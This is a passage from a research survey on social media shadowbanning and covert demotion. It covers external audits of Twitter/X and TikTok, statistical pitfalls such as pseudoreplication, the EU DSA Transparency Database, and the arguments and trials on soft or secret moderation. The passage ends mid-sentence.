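A user who suspects a demotion can ask the platform, but the platform may deny it, and the user has no independent way to check. Cotter (2023), in *"Shadowbanning is not a thing"*, describes "black box gaslighting", in which a platform uses its perceived authority over its own algorithms to make users doubt what they know about how they work. This also makes the users' criticism seem less credible. On this account, secrecy both withholds evidence from users and helps the platform discredit the evidence they have. Cotter developed the idea from interviews with 17 Instagram influencers and from online discussions of shadowbanning.

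A platform's general denial can mislead even if most individual suspicions are mistaken, as the Reddit results suggest. Twitter said in 2018 that it did not shadowban anyone, which was true only under a narrow definition. Nicholas points out that Meta holds a patent, filed in 2011, for showing a blocked comment to its author so that the author "is not made aware that his or her comment was blocked". A Meta spokesperson replied that the company's patents don't necessarily cover the technology it uses.

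Cotter argues that users' understanding has value and that platforms give a partial account of the truth, without claiming that users are always right. An influencer who posts every day may notice a real pattern but misidentify its cause. A platform that answers "shadowbanning is not a thing" dismisses both the pattern and the influencer's explanation for it.

Frequent false accusations can also weaken the deterrent against real misconduct. The study of the TikTok outage calls this the "Suspect's Dividend". If people will accuse a company of political favouritism whatever it does, it has less to lose by actually showing it.

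### Testing millions of accounts from outside

Researchers can automate the second-account test and run it on far more accounts than a user could. *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan, 2020) used software to test more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles in April 2020. The software looked for three restrictions: accounts missing from search suggestions, accounts missing from search results, and posts that other users could not see in a thread.

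The software started from four groups of accounts and followed their interactions to other users. In the neighbourhoods of randomly chosen accounts, 2.34% of profiles had at least one restriction. The rate was 1.97% around suspected bots, 0.74% around celebrities and 0.50% around members of the French parliament. The random group contained only accounts opened before late 2015, because Twitter then switched to a range of ID numbers too large to sample.

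Twitter had blamed bugs for some restrictions. Le Merrer and colleagues reasoned that if a bug affected accounts at random, restricted accounts would be spread evenly, but they found them clustered. In one neighbourhood of 703 accounts, 45.4% were restricted. If each account faced the same 2.34% risk, the probability of this would be about 10⁻³¹⁵. Accounts with a restricted neighbour were nearly four times as likely to be restricted themselves.

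The clustering rules out a bug that affects users uniformly, but not, for example, one that mistakenly flags people who use a certain phrase. People who talk to each other tend to use the same phrases, so that bug would also produce clusters. Clustering is equally compatible with a deliberate policy against spam networks. The study therefore gives strong evidence of what happened to these accounts, but not of why Twitter did it.

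Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes (2021), in *An audit of Twitter’s shadowban sanctions in the United States*, repeated their tests and also checked for a fourth restriction, hiding replies until readers clicked "show more replies". They tested users from 1,607 US counties in six rounds, five in June and July 2020 and one in June 2021. Of 41,092 accounts, 6.2% had a restriction at least once. This is higher than the rate around random accounts in the French study, but the two figures measure different things, because repeated testing catches temporary restrictions that a single check misses and Jaidka and colleagues tested for one more type.

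*Silenced on social media* (Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes, 2023), the team's later article, analysed about 25,000 of the accounts. It found that shadowbans were relatively rare, more common among accounts that behaved like bots, and less common among verified and older accounts. Posts with offensive language and posts on political topics, from both left and right, were more likely to have their replies pushed down. The team's poster, *Are shadowbans effective in checking the spread of misinformation?*, reports that hashtags such as #Pride and #BLM were associated with restrictions in 2020 but not in 2021, so someone who tried to learn the rules from past cases could soon be out of date.

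Both teams' tests produce few false alarms, because a missing account is direct evidence of reduced visibility. Le Merrer and colleagues' software also saved proof that a person could check. But neither team could tell whether Twitter had ranked an account's posts lower in other people's feeds, so an account could pass every test and still have lost half its readers.

### Inferring restrictions from view counts

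Twitter began displaying view counts in late 2022, which let researchers look for reduced reach of any kind. In *Revealing The Secret Power*, Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 million posts by more than nine million users, in two collections, one about military aid to Ukraine and the other about the 2024 US election. To allow for differences in popularity, they divided each post's views by its author's number of followers.

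Posts with links to other websites got far fewer views than posts without them. In the Ukraine data, the median was 0.246 views per follower for posts without links and 0.033 for posts that linked to news outlets. For an author with 10,000 followers, that would mean 2,460 views against 330. In the election data the gap was smaller, at 560 views against 120. The news outlet's political leaning and reliability made little difference.

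The researchers also found large gaps in views per follower between accounts they considered comparable. The Kyiv Independent, a Ukrainian news outlet, had a median of 0.084 views per follower, about 12 times that of RT, a Russian state-sponsored outlet (0.007). People who saw the two outlets' posts shared them at similar rates. Donald Trump's posts received about four times as many views per follower as Kamala Harris's.

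Galeazzi and colleagues take these results as evidence that X's algorithm intervened, but they accept that they could not establish the cause without access to it. The evidence is strongest for links, because the gap appears in both collections and across many kinds of website. But heavy users of links may differ from other authors in other ways. One of the most active accounts posted 38 times a day, and 97.5% of its posts contained links. Comparing each author's posts with and without links would have reduced this problem.

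The comparisons between accounts are weaker evidence. RT and the Kyiv Independent had 258 and 553 posts in the data, enough to show that the gap between them was not due to chance. But they are only two accounts, and they may differ in many ways besides how X treats them. For example, more of one outlet's followers might have stopped using the site.

The methods used on Twitter and X therefore miss different things:

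| Restriction | Le Merrer and colleagues | Jaidka and colleagues | Galeazzi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts hidden from other users | Detectable | Detectable | Views would collapse, but the cause would be unclear |
| Account missing from search or suggestions | Detectable | Detectable | Only if it costs the account many views |
| Replies hidden behind a button | Not tested | Detectable | Not in the main comparison, which left out replies |
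| Posts ranked lower in feeds | Not detectable | Not detectable | Only if the loss is large, and the cause would be unclear |

### How one TikTok dataset gave two answers

View counts can mislead even researchers who have many of them. In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (July 2026), Ibrahim and Girmay asked whether TikTok suppressed one side in three political controversies: US immigration enforcement, Donald Trump, and Israel and Palestine. Before collecting data, they chose 67 accounts with known positions and between about 2,500 and 22 million followers. From 3 to 28 April, they recorded the view counts of these accounts' videos every hour, making 556,946 observations of 2,753 videos.

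Three language models voted on which videos dealt with the chosen controversies, and identified 940. The researchers measured reach as views per 1,000 followers. When they pooled all the hourly observations and compared the two sides, they found a gap on Israel and Palestine with a *p*-value of 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance if the observations were independent and the sides had equal reach. The *p*-value for Trump was too small for the computer to represent. TikTok appeared to be suppressing pro-Palestinian and anti-Trump videos.

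When the researchers gave each account a single value instead, the gap disappeared. The *p*-values rose to 0.81 for Israel and Palestine and 0.71 for Trump. There were too few videos about immigration enforcement to support a conclusion.

The pooled test had made an error called pseudoreplication, which means counting repeated measurements of the same thing as if they were separate pieces of evidence. A video with 50,000 views at noon will have about 50,000 at one o'clock, so the second reading adds almost nothing. Statisticians measure the problem with the design effect, the factor by which a sample overstates the information in it:

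design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the average number of readings per video, and *ρ* is the correlation between readings of the same video. The 940 videos had 173,050 readings, or about 184 each, with a correlation of 0.98. The design effect is therefore 1 + 183 × 0.98, or about 180. Dividing 173,050 by 180 gives the equivalent of about 960 independent readings, roughly one per video.

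Even that is too generous, because videos from the same account share an audience and a style. The comparison of sides used 31 accounts for Trump and 25 for Israel and Palestine. To show how badly pooling can mislead, Ibrahim and Girmay randomly reassigned the accounts to sides 3,000 times, which removed any real difference between the sides. The pooled test still produced a significant gap 95% of the time, compared with 4% for the account-level test, close to the intended 5%.

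The two sides also differed in ways unrelated to their opinions. The median pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the median pro-Israel account, and large accounts tend to get fewer views per follower. Pro-Palestinian accounts posted mostly in Arabic. Their videos were typically less than an hour old at the first reading, while pro-Israel videos were typically 128 hours old and had already gathered most of their views. A separate model that adjusted for followers and video age also showed no significant gap.

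This kind of error has affected public debate. A widely circulated 2023 report by the Network Contagion Research Institute compared the number of posts under 60 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram, and inferred that TikTok was probably suppressing some topics. Ibrahim and Girmay note that the report did not adjust for the platforms' different ages or audiences, yet such comparisons appeared in testimony before Congress.

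### What the TikTok result leaves open

The account-level result limits how large a difference in reach between the two sides could have gone unnoticed, but it does not show that TikTok treats them equally. The researchers measured the difference with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random account from one side has more reach than a random account from the other, minus the chance of the reverse. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no difference. With 95% confidence, they could rule out a delta beyond about 0.5 in either direction.

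If the logarithm of reach varies between accounts with a standard deviation of 1, a delta of 0.5 corresponds to cutting the reach of every account on one side by about 60%. A 20% cut would give a delta of only about 0.13, well within the range the study could not exclude. If reach varies more than this, the study could have missed even cuts of more than 60%.

The design also could not detect some large interventions. If TikTok had demoted political videos from both sides equally, a comparison between the sides would have shown no difference. The study also did not test for the demotion of particular posts within an account. A creator outside the 67 accounts can learn little from the study about their own case.

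Ibrahim and Girmay did find one clear difference. Viewers of anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos liked, shared and saved them more often per view than viewers of the opposing videos did, with deltas of 0.51 and 0.64. This shows the design can detect large effects. They think a more engaged audience explains the data better than suppression does, but acknowledge that high engagement does not rule suppression out. A demotion that kept videos away from strangers could raise engagement per view, because the remaining viewers would mostly be fans.

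### Why false alarms and missed demotions go together

Suppose a platform secretly cuts the reach of 200 creators by 20% and leaves another 9,800 alone. Each of the 10,000 creators compares 30 posts from before the relevant date with 30 from after it, and concludes that the platform has demoted them if their typical views have fallen by more than some percentage. With the same assumptions as before, including a standard deviation of 1, the results would be roughly as follows:

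| Fall that convinces the creator | Demoted creators who notice | Demoted creators who miss it | Other creators who wrongly suspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 | 140 | 820 |
| 40% | 27 | 173 | 235 |
| 50% | 7 | 193 | 36 |

Creators who demand stronger evidence make fewer false accusations but miss more real demotions. Both errors occur because views vary a great deal from post to post, and nobody outside the platform can see how many views a post would have received without the intervention. More posts would help, but not enough. With 315 posts on each side of the date and a threshold of 15%, about 155 of the demoted creators would conclude that they had been demoted, but so would about 200 creators whom the platform had left alone.

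Hidden demotions would produce a high rate of false suspicions even if every creator did the statistics correctly, so a high rate is not evidence that demotions are rare or that users are unusually paranoid. A lack of proven cases is also not evidence that nothing happened.

The platform can avoid this problem by creating the baseline that creators lack. It can randomly exempt some posts from a penalty to estimate how the others would have done without it. With 10,000 posts in each group and the same variation in views, it could detect a cut of about 4%. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* reports two randomised trials of filtering that Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, ran with 200,000 users.

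## What can audits and mandatory reports show about the whole system?

A creator who suspects a demotion has only one account's view counts to examine, but an auditor can compare hundreds of accounts and millions of posts and measure differences too small to see in one account. In the European Union, platforms must file a record of each moderation decision in a public database, which in principle lets anyone check what platforms restrict without running an experiment.

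Recommender audits mostly take one of three forms:

- Researchers create test accounts and record what the platform shows them.
- Real users let researchers record their feeds, which is known as data donation.
- Researchers or the platform randomly assign real users to different feeds and compare the results.

In all of them, researchers see what the platform shows readers and have to infer which authors lose readers as a result.

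### Test accounts

Researchers know everything about a test account, often called a sock puppet, because they created it. If two such accounts differ only in whom they follow and consistently get different feeds, the platform must be responding to that difference.

Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, ran 120 test accounts on X from 2 October to 19 November 2024, around the US presidential election. Thirty accounts followed left-leaning media and Democratic politicians, thirty followed right-leaning media and Republican politicians, thirty followed outlets near the centre and both parties' candidates, and thirty followed nobody. None of the accounts liked or clicked on anything. A program collected their "For You" feeds four times a day and gathered 9.79 million posts.

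X showed the accounts that followed nobody more content from right-leaning authors than from left-leaning ones. Among the 100 authors it recommended to them most, right-leaning authors received 31% of the exposure and left-leaning authors 21%.

Measuring what the other accounts saw required a baseline. A chronological feed could not supply one for posts by strangers, because it is built from the accounts a user follows. Ye and colleagues therefore used the balanced accounts. If *E* is the number of times an author appears per 1,000 posts, with posts near the top of the feed counting for more, the author's amplification in left-leaning feeds is

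*a* = (*E*(left) + 1) / (*E*(balanced) + 1) − 1

An author with a score of 5 in the balanced feeds and 2 in the left-leaning ones has an amplification of 3/6 − 1, or −50%. By this measure, X showed left-leaning accounts less of Elon Musk and right-leaning accounts less of several liberal commentators. An author who loses readers on the left through personalisation may gain as many on the right, so these results do not mean that X penalised any of these people.

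TikTok chooses almost every video its users see, so its recommendations matter more. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) reported 323 experiments with test accounts over 27 weeks in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. Their preprint, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), describes the procedure. Each week the researchers opened 21 accounts that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. On the first day, 18 of them watched up to 400 videos favouring one party. For the next six days, all 21 watched whatever TikTok recommended, pausing for an hour after every ten videos to avoid being detected as bots.

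TikTok accounts that started with Republican videos received about 11.5% more content matching their party than accounts that started with Democratic ones. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side, most of it attacking Democrats. Differences in likes, views and other engagement did not explain the gap. But the researchers could classify only the recommended videos with English transcripts, about a quarter of the total, and they could not see how TikTok produced the skew. It could have demoted Democratic videos, promoted Republican ones or relied on predictions of users' interests that happened to favour one side.

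Audits using accounts that never click also can't show how a feed adapts to its reader. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to make the accounts behave more like people. From 5 to 28 November 2024, they ran 1,120 accounts on X, based on 14 personas built from census data and political surveys. For each post, a language model playing the persona chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The researchers gave some accounts a different age, gender or location from others with the same persona, but left the model's instructions unchanged. A consistent difference between those accounts' feeds would show how X responded to the changed detail.

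The "For You" feed contained more toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning posts than the chronological feed. It did not significantly amplify left-leaning posts overall, and it showed right-leaning personas fewer of them. Changing a persona's age, gender or location made little difference on average but affected some personas in different directions, which an audit that reported only the average would have missed.

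The agents still act as a language model predicts such people would. Any bias in the model affects all accounts with the same persona, so it matters little when researchers compare those accounts, but it matters more if someone uses the results to estimate what real conservatives or progressives see.

### Feeds donated by real users

Donated feeds show what people receive. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) uses feeds logged from Twitter users in February 2023. Their chronological feeds contained posts from about 4,800 accounts they did not follow and 7,400 that they did, because a repost brings in the original author. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) discusses the problem that the person who reposted may have found the post through the algorithm. A chronological feed is therefore not entirely free of algorithmic influence.

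In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used a browser extension to save the first 100 posts that each participant would see in X's chronological and algorithmic feeds. At the start of the study 784 people ran the extension, and 599 ran it at the end. News organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feeds and 11% of those in the algorithmic feeds. Political activists wrote 22% of the posts in the chronological feeds and 27% of those in the algorithmic feeds.

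The drop for news is large, and it fits the finding by Galeazzi and colleagues that posts with links get fewer views. It does not prove that X penalises news, because a ranking that favours popular posts could also push news down. Posts in the algorithmic feeds averaged about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feeds.

Donated data has two other weaknesses. The people who install such an extension may differ from those who don't, and each person's feed reflects years of following and clicking, which makes it hard to separate the platform's choices from the user's.

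### Random assignment to different feeds

Random assignment deals with the second weakness, because it makes the groups similar on average in everything except the feed. When Twitter introduced its algorithmic feed in 2016, it kept a random group of users on the chronological one. Huszár and colleagues used this group in a 2022 study and found that the algorithm amplified right-leaning content in six of seven countries. But when they examined politicians individually, they found no significant link between party and amplification, according to *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*.

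Outside researchers have to ask people to change their settings. Gauthier and colleagues paid active US users of X to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made users 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

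The accounts people followed help to explain this asymmetry. Users who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, and users who switched it off kept following the accounts they already had. (The two groups had also chosen different feeds before the study, so they may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure.) The lasting effect on whom people follow is another problem with using the chronological feed as a baseline. People who turn the algorithm off do not get the feed they would have had without it, because it has already influenced which accounts they follow. That influence may also be why experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 changed people's feeds substantially but their attitudes very little.

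A browser extension gives researchers finer control. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment in which an extension intercepted the posts that X sent to participants' browsers in batches of 35. A server then moved political posts up or down the list if they expressed hostility to the other party or to democracy. This changed how participants felt about the opposing party. Because the researchers reranked the posts themselves, they knew exactly which ones had moved and how far. But the experiment doesn't show whether X itself demotes anyone or how many readers a demoted author loses.

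### When the ranking changes during a study

An audit describes the ranking only as it stood during the study. Gauthier and colleagues warn that a platform can change its algorithm partway through without the researchers knowing. How much such a change harms the study depends on what the researchers are comparing.

Suppose 10% of the posts in a platform's algorithmic feed normally come from unreliable sources, compared with 5% in its chronological feed. Halfway through a study that randomly assigns users to the two feeds, the platform cuts the algorithmic feed's share to 4%. The researchers would find an average of 7% against 5%, and might conclude that the algorithm slightly favours unreliable sources. The average is correct, but the algorithmic feed's share was five points higher than the chronological feed's in the first half of the study and one point lower in the second.

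A before-and-after comparison would be worse. If everyone used the chronological feed in the first half and the algorithmic feed in the second, the researchers would see unreliable content fall from 5% to 4% and conclude that the algorithm reduces it, when the algorithm normally doubles it.

Ibrahim and colleagues guarded against this in their TikTok study by comparing Republican and Democratic accounts from the same state and week, since a change in the ranking would have affected both. TikTok's bot detection became stricter after 11 November 2024 and forced them to stop, though they had planned to continue until after the presidential inauguration in January.

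Publication also takes time. Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment in 2023, and *Nature* published it in February 2026, a month after X released code for a ranker adapted from Grok. The study is still good evidence that a feed algorithm can shift political opinions, but weak evidence of what X's feed does now.

### What the EU's database contains

Mandatory reports avoid some of these difficulties because the platform itself records what it did. When an online platform sends a user a statement of reasons, it must also submit a version without personal data to the DSA Transparency Database, which opened in September 2023. The public can follow moderation decisions there "in almost real-time", according to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*.

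A record can have up to 35 attributes, some optional. They cover much of what the notice to the user must contain, such as the restriction, the facts and the rule behind it. The platform must also choose one of 17 categories, such as animal welfare or the protection of minors. The record does not include the content itself and has no attribute for the size of a demotion.

In July 2026 the database listed about 3.07 billion statements from the previous six months, or about 17 million a day, according to the European Commission's *Statements of Reasons*. A few marketplaces account for much of this. Google Shopping alone reports hundreds of millions of product delistings in a month, according to *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, a site that tallies the data by platform.

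The overall share of "visibility" restrictions is therefore weak evidence of how often social media platforms demote posts. The label is also too broad, since under the DSA it covers removal, disabled access and demotion. To count demotions, a researcher has to select a platform and then the specific measure. The count would still omit changes to the ranking formula, which require no statement.

### How reliable the records are

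Platforms can fill in every required field of a report and still disclose little. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.58 billion statements that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU filed between March and October 2024. All eight filled in the required attributes. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn never used the optional ones, and the other four rarely did. On average, the platforms put about 41% of their statements in a catch-all category called "scope of platform service", almost the same share as when the database opened.

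The database's design may partly explain why platforms choose a vague category. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) quotes an estimate that more than 99.8% of statements cite the platform's own terms instead of a law. Yet most of the categories describe types of harm rather than contractual rules, and they overlap. For example, nudity appears under "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", although another category covers similar material. A platform that picks this vague category may therefore be describing its decision accurately.

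Some records are harder to excuse. On a single day, TikTok filed more than 12,000 statements that dated the restriction before the content was posted. X reported that it made 99% of its decisions entirely by hand and always on the day the content appeared, even though it mostly restricted synthetic media, which people cannot easily detect at scale. X's transparency reports, which the DSA also requires, mention some automation, and the court in Mekić's data access case found some too.

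*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) found a similar conflict for Facebook and Instagram. In their transparency reports, the platforms described extensive use of fully automated moderation, but their records in the database showed none. An outsider can see that the two sources disagree but cannot tell which is wrong.

The European Parliament elections of June 2024 offered a test of whether the database could reveal a platform's response to a known risk. The platforms' risk assessments described special measures for the elections, such as extra monitoring and dedicated teams. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues looked for signs of these measures in the number of statements and the time platforms took to act, and found no meaningful change. In the clearest exception, LinkedIn restricted a burst of comments as election misinformation on 11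 September, about 45 days after users had posted them. The researchers could identify the burst because LinkedIn had used the specific category for elections.

The platforms may have done little, or they may have acted in ways that produce no statements. If a platform temporarily slowed the spread of all political posts, as Facebook did with its break-glass measures, the database might not show it. A stable number of statements is therefore weak evidence that a platform did not change its ranking.

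### Could someone challenge a decision using its record?

In *Record Sufficiency* (November 2026), Brandes asked what a reader would need from a record to understand a decision, know its limits, work through it again and challenge it. Brandes derived ten questions from these uses and applied them to one real statement from each of 25 platforms, including Reddit, Pinterest and Airbnb. Six of the questions are particularly relevant to challenging a decision.

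| Question | Does the database have a field for it? | Statements with a full answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what decided? | Yes | 25 |
| What material was the decision based on? | Yes | 7 |
| Which rule applied, and why? | Yes | 7 |
| What must remain true for the restriction to stand? | No | 1 |
| Can someone work through the decision again? | No | 0 |
| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | No | 0 |

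Under a stricter reading of the answers, only one statement explained why the rule applied. One platform entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. Another listed five possible reasons for a restriction and indicated that the one that applied was that the content was not in German, but it recorded the content's language as German.

The sample is small, and a language model coded it before Brandes checked the coding. Platforms may still tell users how to appeal, even though the public records omit this information. The DSA requires it only in the notice to the user, and Brandes did not examine the notices. Being unable to retrace a decision is more troubling for demotions, because checking one requires the classifier's score, the threshold and the multiplier, and the database has no dedicated field for any of them.

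### Researchers' access to internal data

Researchers could learn more by comparing the public records with a platform's internal ones. Article 40 of the DSA lets some researchers request non-public data from services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must belong to a recognised research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and want to study systemic risks, such as threats to elections or fundamental rights. If a request succeeds, the platform may have to send them the data or let them analyse it in a secure environment. Regulators can separately demand an explanation of how a recommender system works.

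Tessa, Amram and colleagues propose using this access to reconstruct statements of reasons from a platform's own data and compare them with the ones it filed. For demotions, researchers could count the posts that carried a reach-limiting label but had no matching statement. However, in 2025 the same group described difficulties getting access, including obscure forms, restrictive criteria and slow, vague replies from platforms. In October 2026, Ranucci and colleagues wrote that access still had not proved reliable.

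The Commission has punished one platform partly over this. It opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and two years later fined the company €120 million for the deceptive design of its paid blue checkmark and for failings in its advertising archive and in researchers' access to data. X has appealed. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) points out that the decision did not concern ranking.

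Article 40 does not mention source code, but it does not rule out requests for it. To see how useful such access would be, Bekavac and Mayer audited a repository of about 615,000 lines that X had updated in 2025. They started with the finished feed and traced each decision back through the code until they found its origin or reached something X had not released. They found 13 such gaps, including the ranking models, the instructions Grok follows when it labels posts, and the 30 weights then in use. (X has since published weights for its newer system.) They also found 36 references to settings that belonged to abandoned code from 2023. An auditor who did not check whether that code still ran could have accused X of things it no longer did.

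A rule becomes harder to audit when it moves from readable code into a model, as X's treatment of paid accounts shows. In 2023, X's code multiplied the scores of authors with the paid checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. In the 2025 version, those multipliers no longer ran, and the ranking model took the checkmark as one of its inputs and learned how much it should count. Anyone could read the old advantage in the code, but to measure the new one, an auditor would need access to the model to run it on matched posts with the checkmark switched on and off.

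### From a group to one person

That kind of test could also show an author how a label had changed a particular post's score. But Article 40 gives researchers data for studying systemic risks, not for settling individual complaints, and the author has no right to use it.

Audits are much better at detecting bias between groups, even when the platform has notified nobody, as long as the bias is large enough and researchers don't count repeated readings of the same account as separate evidence. But a finding about a group does not show how the platform treated each member. If a group's reach is 20% lower than it should be, and its members have equal audiences, the platform may have cut every member's reach by 20%, or it may have cut half the members' reach by 40% and left the rest unchanged.

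A freelance journalist whose posts on X get half as many views as before might suspect that the algorithm is the cause. The evidence that the algorithm showed users less news in 2023 would make this suspicion more plausible, but the journalist would need X's records for their account to confirm it.

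## Are there good reasons to act softly or silently?

In May 2019 a supporter of President Trump slowed down footage of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, to make her seem drunk. YouTube removed the video. Twitter and Facebook left it up, but Facebook warned people who tried to share it that fact-checkers had written about it. Goldman (2021), in *Content Moderation Remedies*, takes the episode as a sign that platforms have useful options between deleting a post and doing nothing.

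A platform that secretly demotes posts needs to defend two claims: that demotion is better than deletion, and that demotion would not work if authors knew about it. Evidence for the first claim doesn't support the second, because a platform can announce a mild penalty, as X does with its labelled reach limits.

### The case for milder measures

Goldman lists dozens of measures that online services have used against rule-breaking, including eleven that restrict visibility. Some services stop other users from sharing a post. Epinions, a consumer review site, showed poorly rated reviews only to logged-in users.

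Goldman proposes matching a service's response to the severity of the violation. On a scale from 0 (no violation) to 100 (the worst possible), the service would choose a point above which it always removes content. Below that point, it would respond more mildly to less severe violations.

Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, reaches a similar position from the principle of proportionality, which courts in most countries outside the United States use to decide rights cases. Under this principle, an authority may limit speech for a legitimate purpose, but only by the least restrictive means of achieving it. If demoting a misleading post would prevent the harm, deleting it goes too far.

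Milder measures may also suit cases where the platform is unsure. For example, it often cannot tell whether a damaging claim about someone is false. Goldman compares a mild measure here to a preliminary injunction, which a court can grant before deciding who is right. The post stays up while more facts emerge, readers can correct it, and people who file bogus complaints to silence someone gain less.

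Uncertainty alone does not justify a partial penalty, however. Suppose a post has a probability *p* of breaking a rule, and the platform cuts its reach by a fraction *c*. If the post does break the rule, the cut prevents harm worth *c*. If it doesn't, the cut costs an innocent author *c*. The expected benefit is

*pc* − (1 − *p*)*c* = (2*p* − 1)*c*

The platform does best to remove the post when *p* is above 50% and to leave it alone when *p* is below 50%. A partial cut is never the best choice unless losing a whole audience is more than twice as bad as losing half of it. For example, if the innocent author's loss is *c*² instead of *c*, the best cut is *p*/[2(1 − *p*)], up to a maximum of 100%.

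| Probability that the post breaks the rule | Best cut in reach |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 33% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 67% or more | 100% |

This assumption is plausible for many posts because, unlike a deleted post, a demoted one can still be linked to, answered and found by followers.

Flexibility also has drawbacks. In Goldman's example, a reviewer who spends a minute on each case and another ten seconds choosing among penalties has over 15% more work and more chances to treat similar cases differently. Critics of proportionality object that weighing each case in context makes decisions less predictable.

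This argument gives no reason for secrecy. Douek counts openness among the main benefits of proportionality, since people can criticise a judgement only if they can see what the decision-maker weighed. Douek does accept lighter procedures for lighter measures. A platform might owe a user less explanation or review when it adds an information link to their post about 5G than when it closes their account. By the same reasoning, a brief automatic notice might be enough for a mild demotion.

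### The argument from adversaries

Secret measures are best suited to people who would evade any measure they knew about. A spammer who learns of a block can open a new account, but one who doesn't know about it may keep writing posts that nobody sees.

Open penalties work less well on such people. Goldman discusses a "pyramid of sanctions" devised by John Braithwaite, a scholar of regulation, in which the authority starts with persuasion, then moves to warnings, and then to punishments. This works if offenders want to stay in the community, but not if they plan to do harm once and leave, or can return under another name. Hojati and Nault point out that secrecy also makes it harder to work out how a platform's detection software operates. European law accepts part of this argument. The DSA requires no notice for spam, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal let X withhold the exact times of its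 automated actions.

But secrecy hides demotions much better from ordinary users than from the professionals it is supposed to stop, because professionals can run large tests. By the earlier estimate, an ordinary user who posts once a day needs 630 days to detect a 20% cut in reach. A spammer with 100 accounts that each post ten times a day could post 500 copies of each of two messages and learn within a day or so which one the platform demotes.

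This reply only partly answers the argument. Testing takes effort that a lone harasser may never make, and every notice would tell a spammer what they would otherwise have to test for. A platform could limit the exemption to accounts it has strong evidence are spamming, but anyone it wrongly classified as a spammer wouldn't get the notice they needed to object.

Platforms also gain from secrecy in ways unrelated to spammers. Hojati and Nault list fewer appeals and less backlash among the benefits. They built a mathematical model of an ad-funded platform whose users range from moderate to extreme. In the model, users enjoy posting and reading, dislike reading content much more extreme than their own, and decide whether to join based partly on how likely they think shadowbanning is.

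In the model, removing content drives extreme users away, while shadowbanning can keep them because they don't know that nobody sees their posts. The platform has more users and higher profits with shadowbanning than with removal, and it usually suppresses more content. Users as a group can be better off with shadowbanning than with removal if they are moderately suspicious and care more about reading than posting, but they are never better off than with no moderation. When Hojati and Nault assumed that more extreme users were also more suspicious, shadowbanning left users, and society as a whole, worse off than either removal or no moderation. These results are theoretical, but they show how a platform could profit from secrecy even if secrecy did nothing to stop evasion.

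### The Nextdoor trials

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* reports two randomised trials on Nextdoor of whether hiding offensive content also improves users' behaviour. Each trial filtered offensive content for 50,000 users and showed everything to another 50,000.

The 2022 trial covered comments in the United States. Nextdoor hid a comment if a member had reported it as hurtful or harmful and a model predicted that community moderators would vote to remove it. Readers could switch the filter off, but rarely did. Views of offensive comments fell by only 12%, probably because many people had read the comments before anyone reported them. The trial found no significant effect on eleven other measures, including visits, reading and posting.

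The second trial, which began in November 2023, tested a much stronger filter in four English-speaking countries. Software scored posts and comments for toxicity almost as soon as people wrote them, and Nextdoor hid from the newsfeed any that scored at least 0.70 out of 1. Views of offensive posts fell by 95% and views of offensive comments by about 70%. But over the next 60 days, people in the filtered group visited, read and posted about as much as the others, and wrote no fewer offensive posts or comments. The only significant change among the other 13 measures was a slight fall in the average toxicity of the comments they read.

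A platform worried about losing users could therefore hide almost all offensive posts without measurably reducing activity. The finding about offensive writing is less certain because so few people wrote offensive comments. The researchers say they could reliably detect effects of 0.02 standard deviations, which is a change of about 7% in visits but roughly half the average number of offensive comments, so the trial could have missed a substantial drop in them.

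The trials also did not test how hiding people's posts affects them. Nextdoor randomised readers, so an offensive post disappeared from the feeds of readers in the filtered group whichever group its author belonged to. The finding that seeing less offensive content did not noticeably change behaviour therefore applies only to readers.

### The Facebook study

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) examined commenters, using 412 million comments that adults in the United States posted on Facebook between June and August 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment from anyone who had not chosen to see all comments, without warning the commenter. Above a higher threshold, it deleted the comment and sent the commenter a warning. It also blocked people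 with a recent violation from posting for 24 hours.

Comments just above a threshold closely resemble those just below it, so comparing what their authors did next approximates an experiment. The match between score and action was imperfect, because user reports and other systems also affected what Facebook did. The researchers therefore calculated

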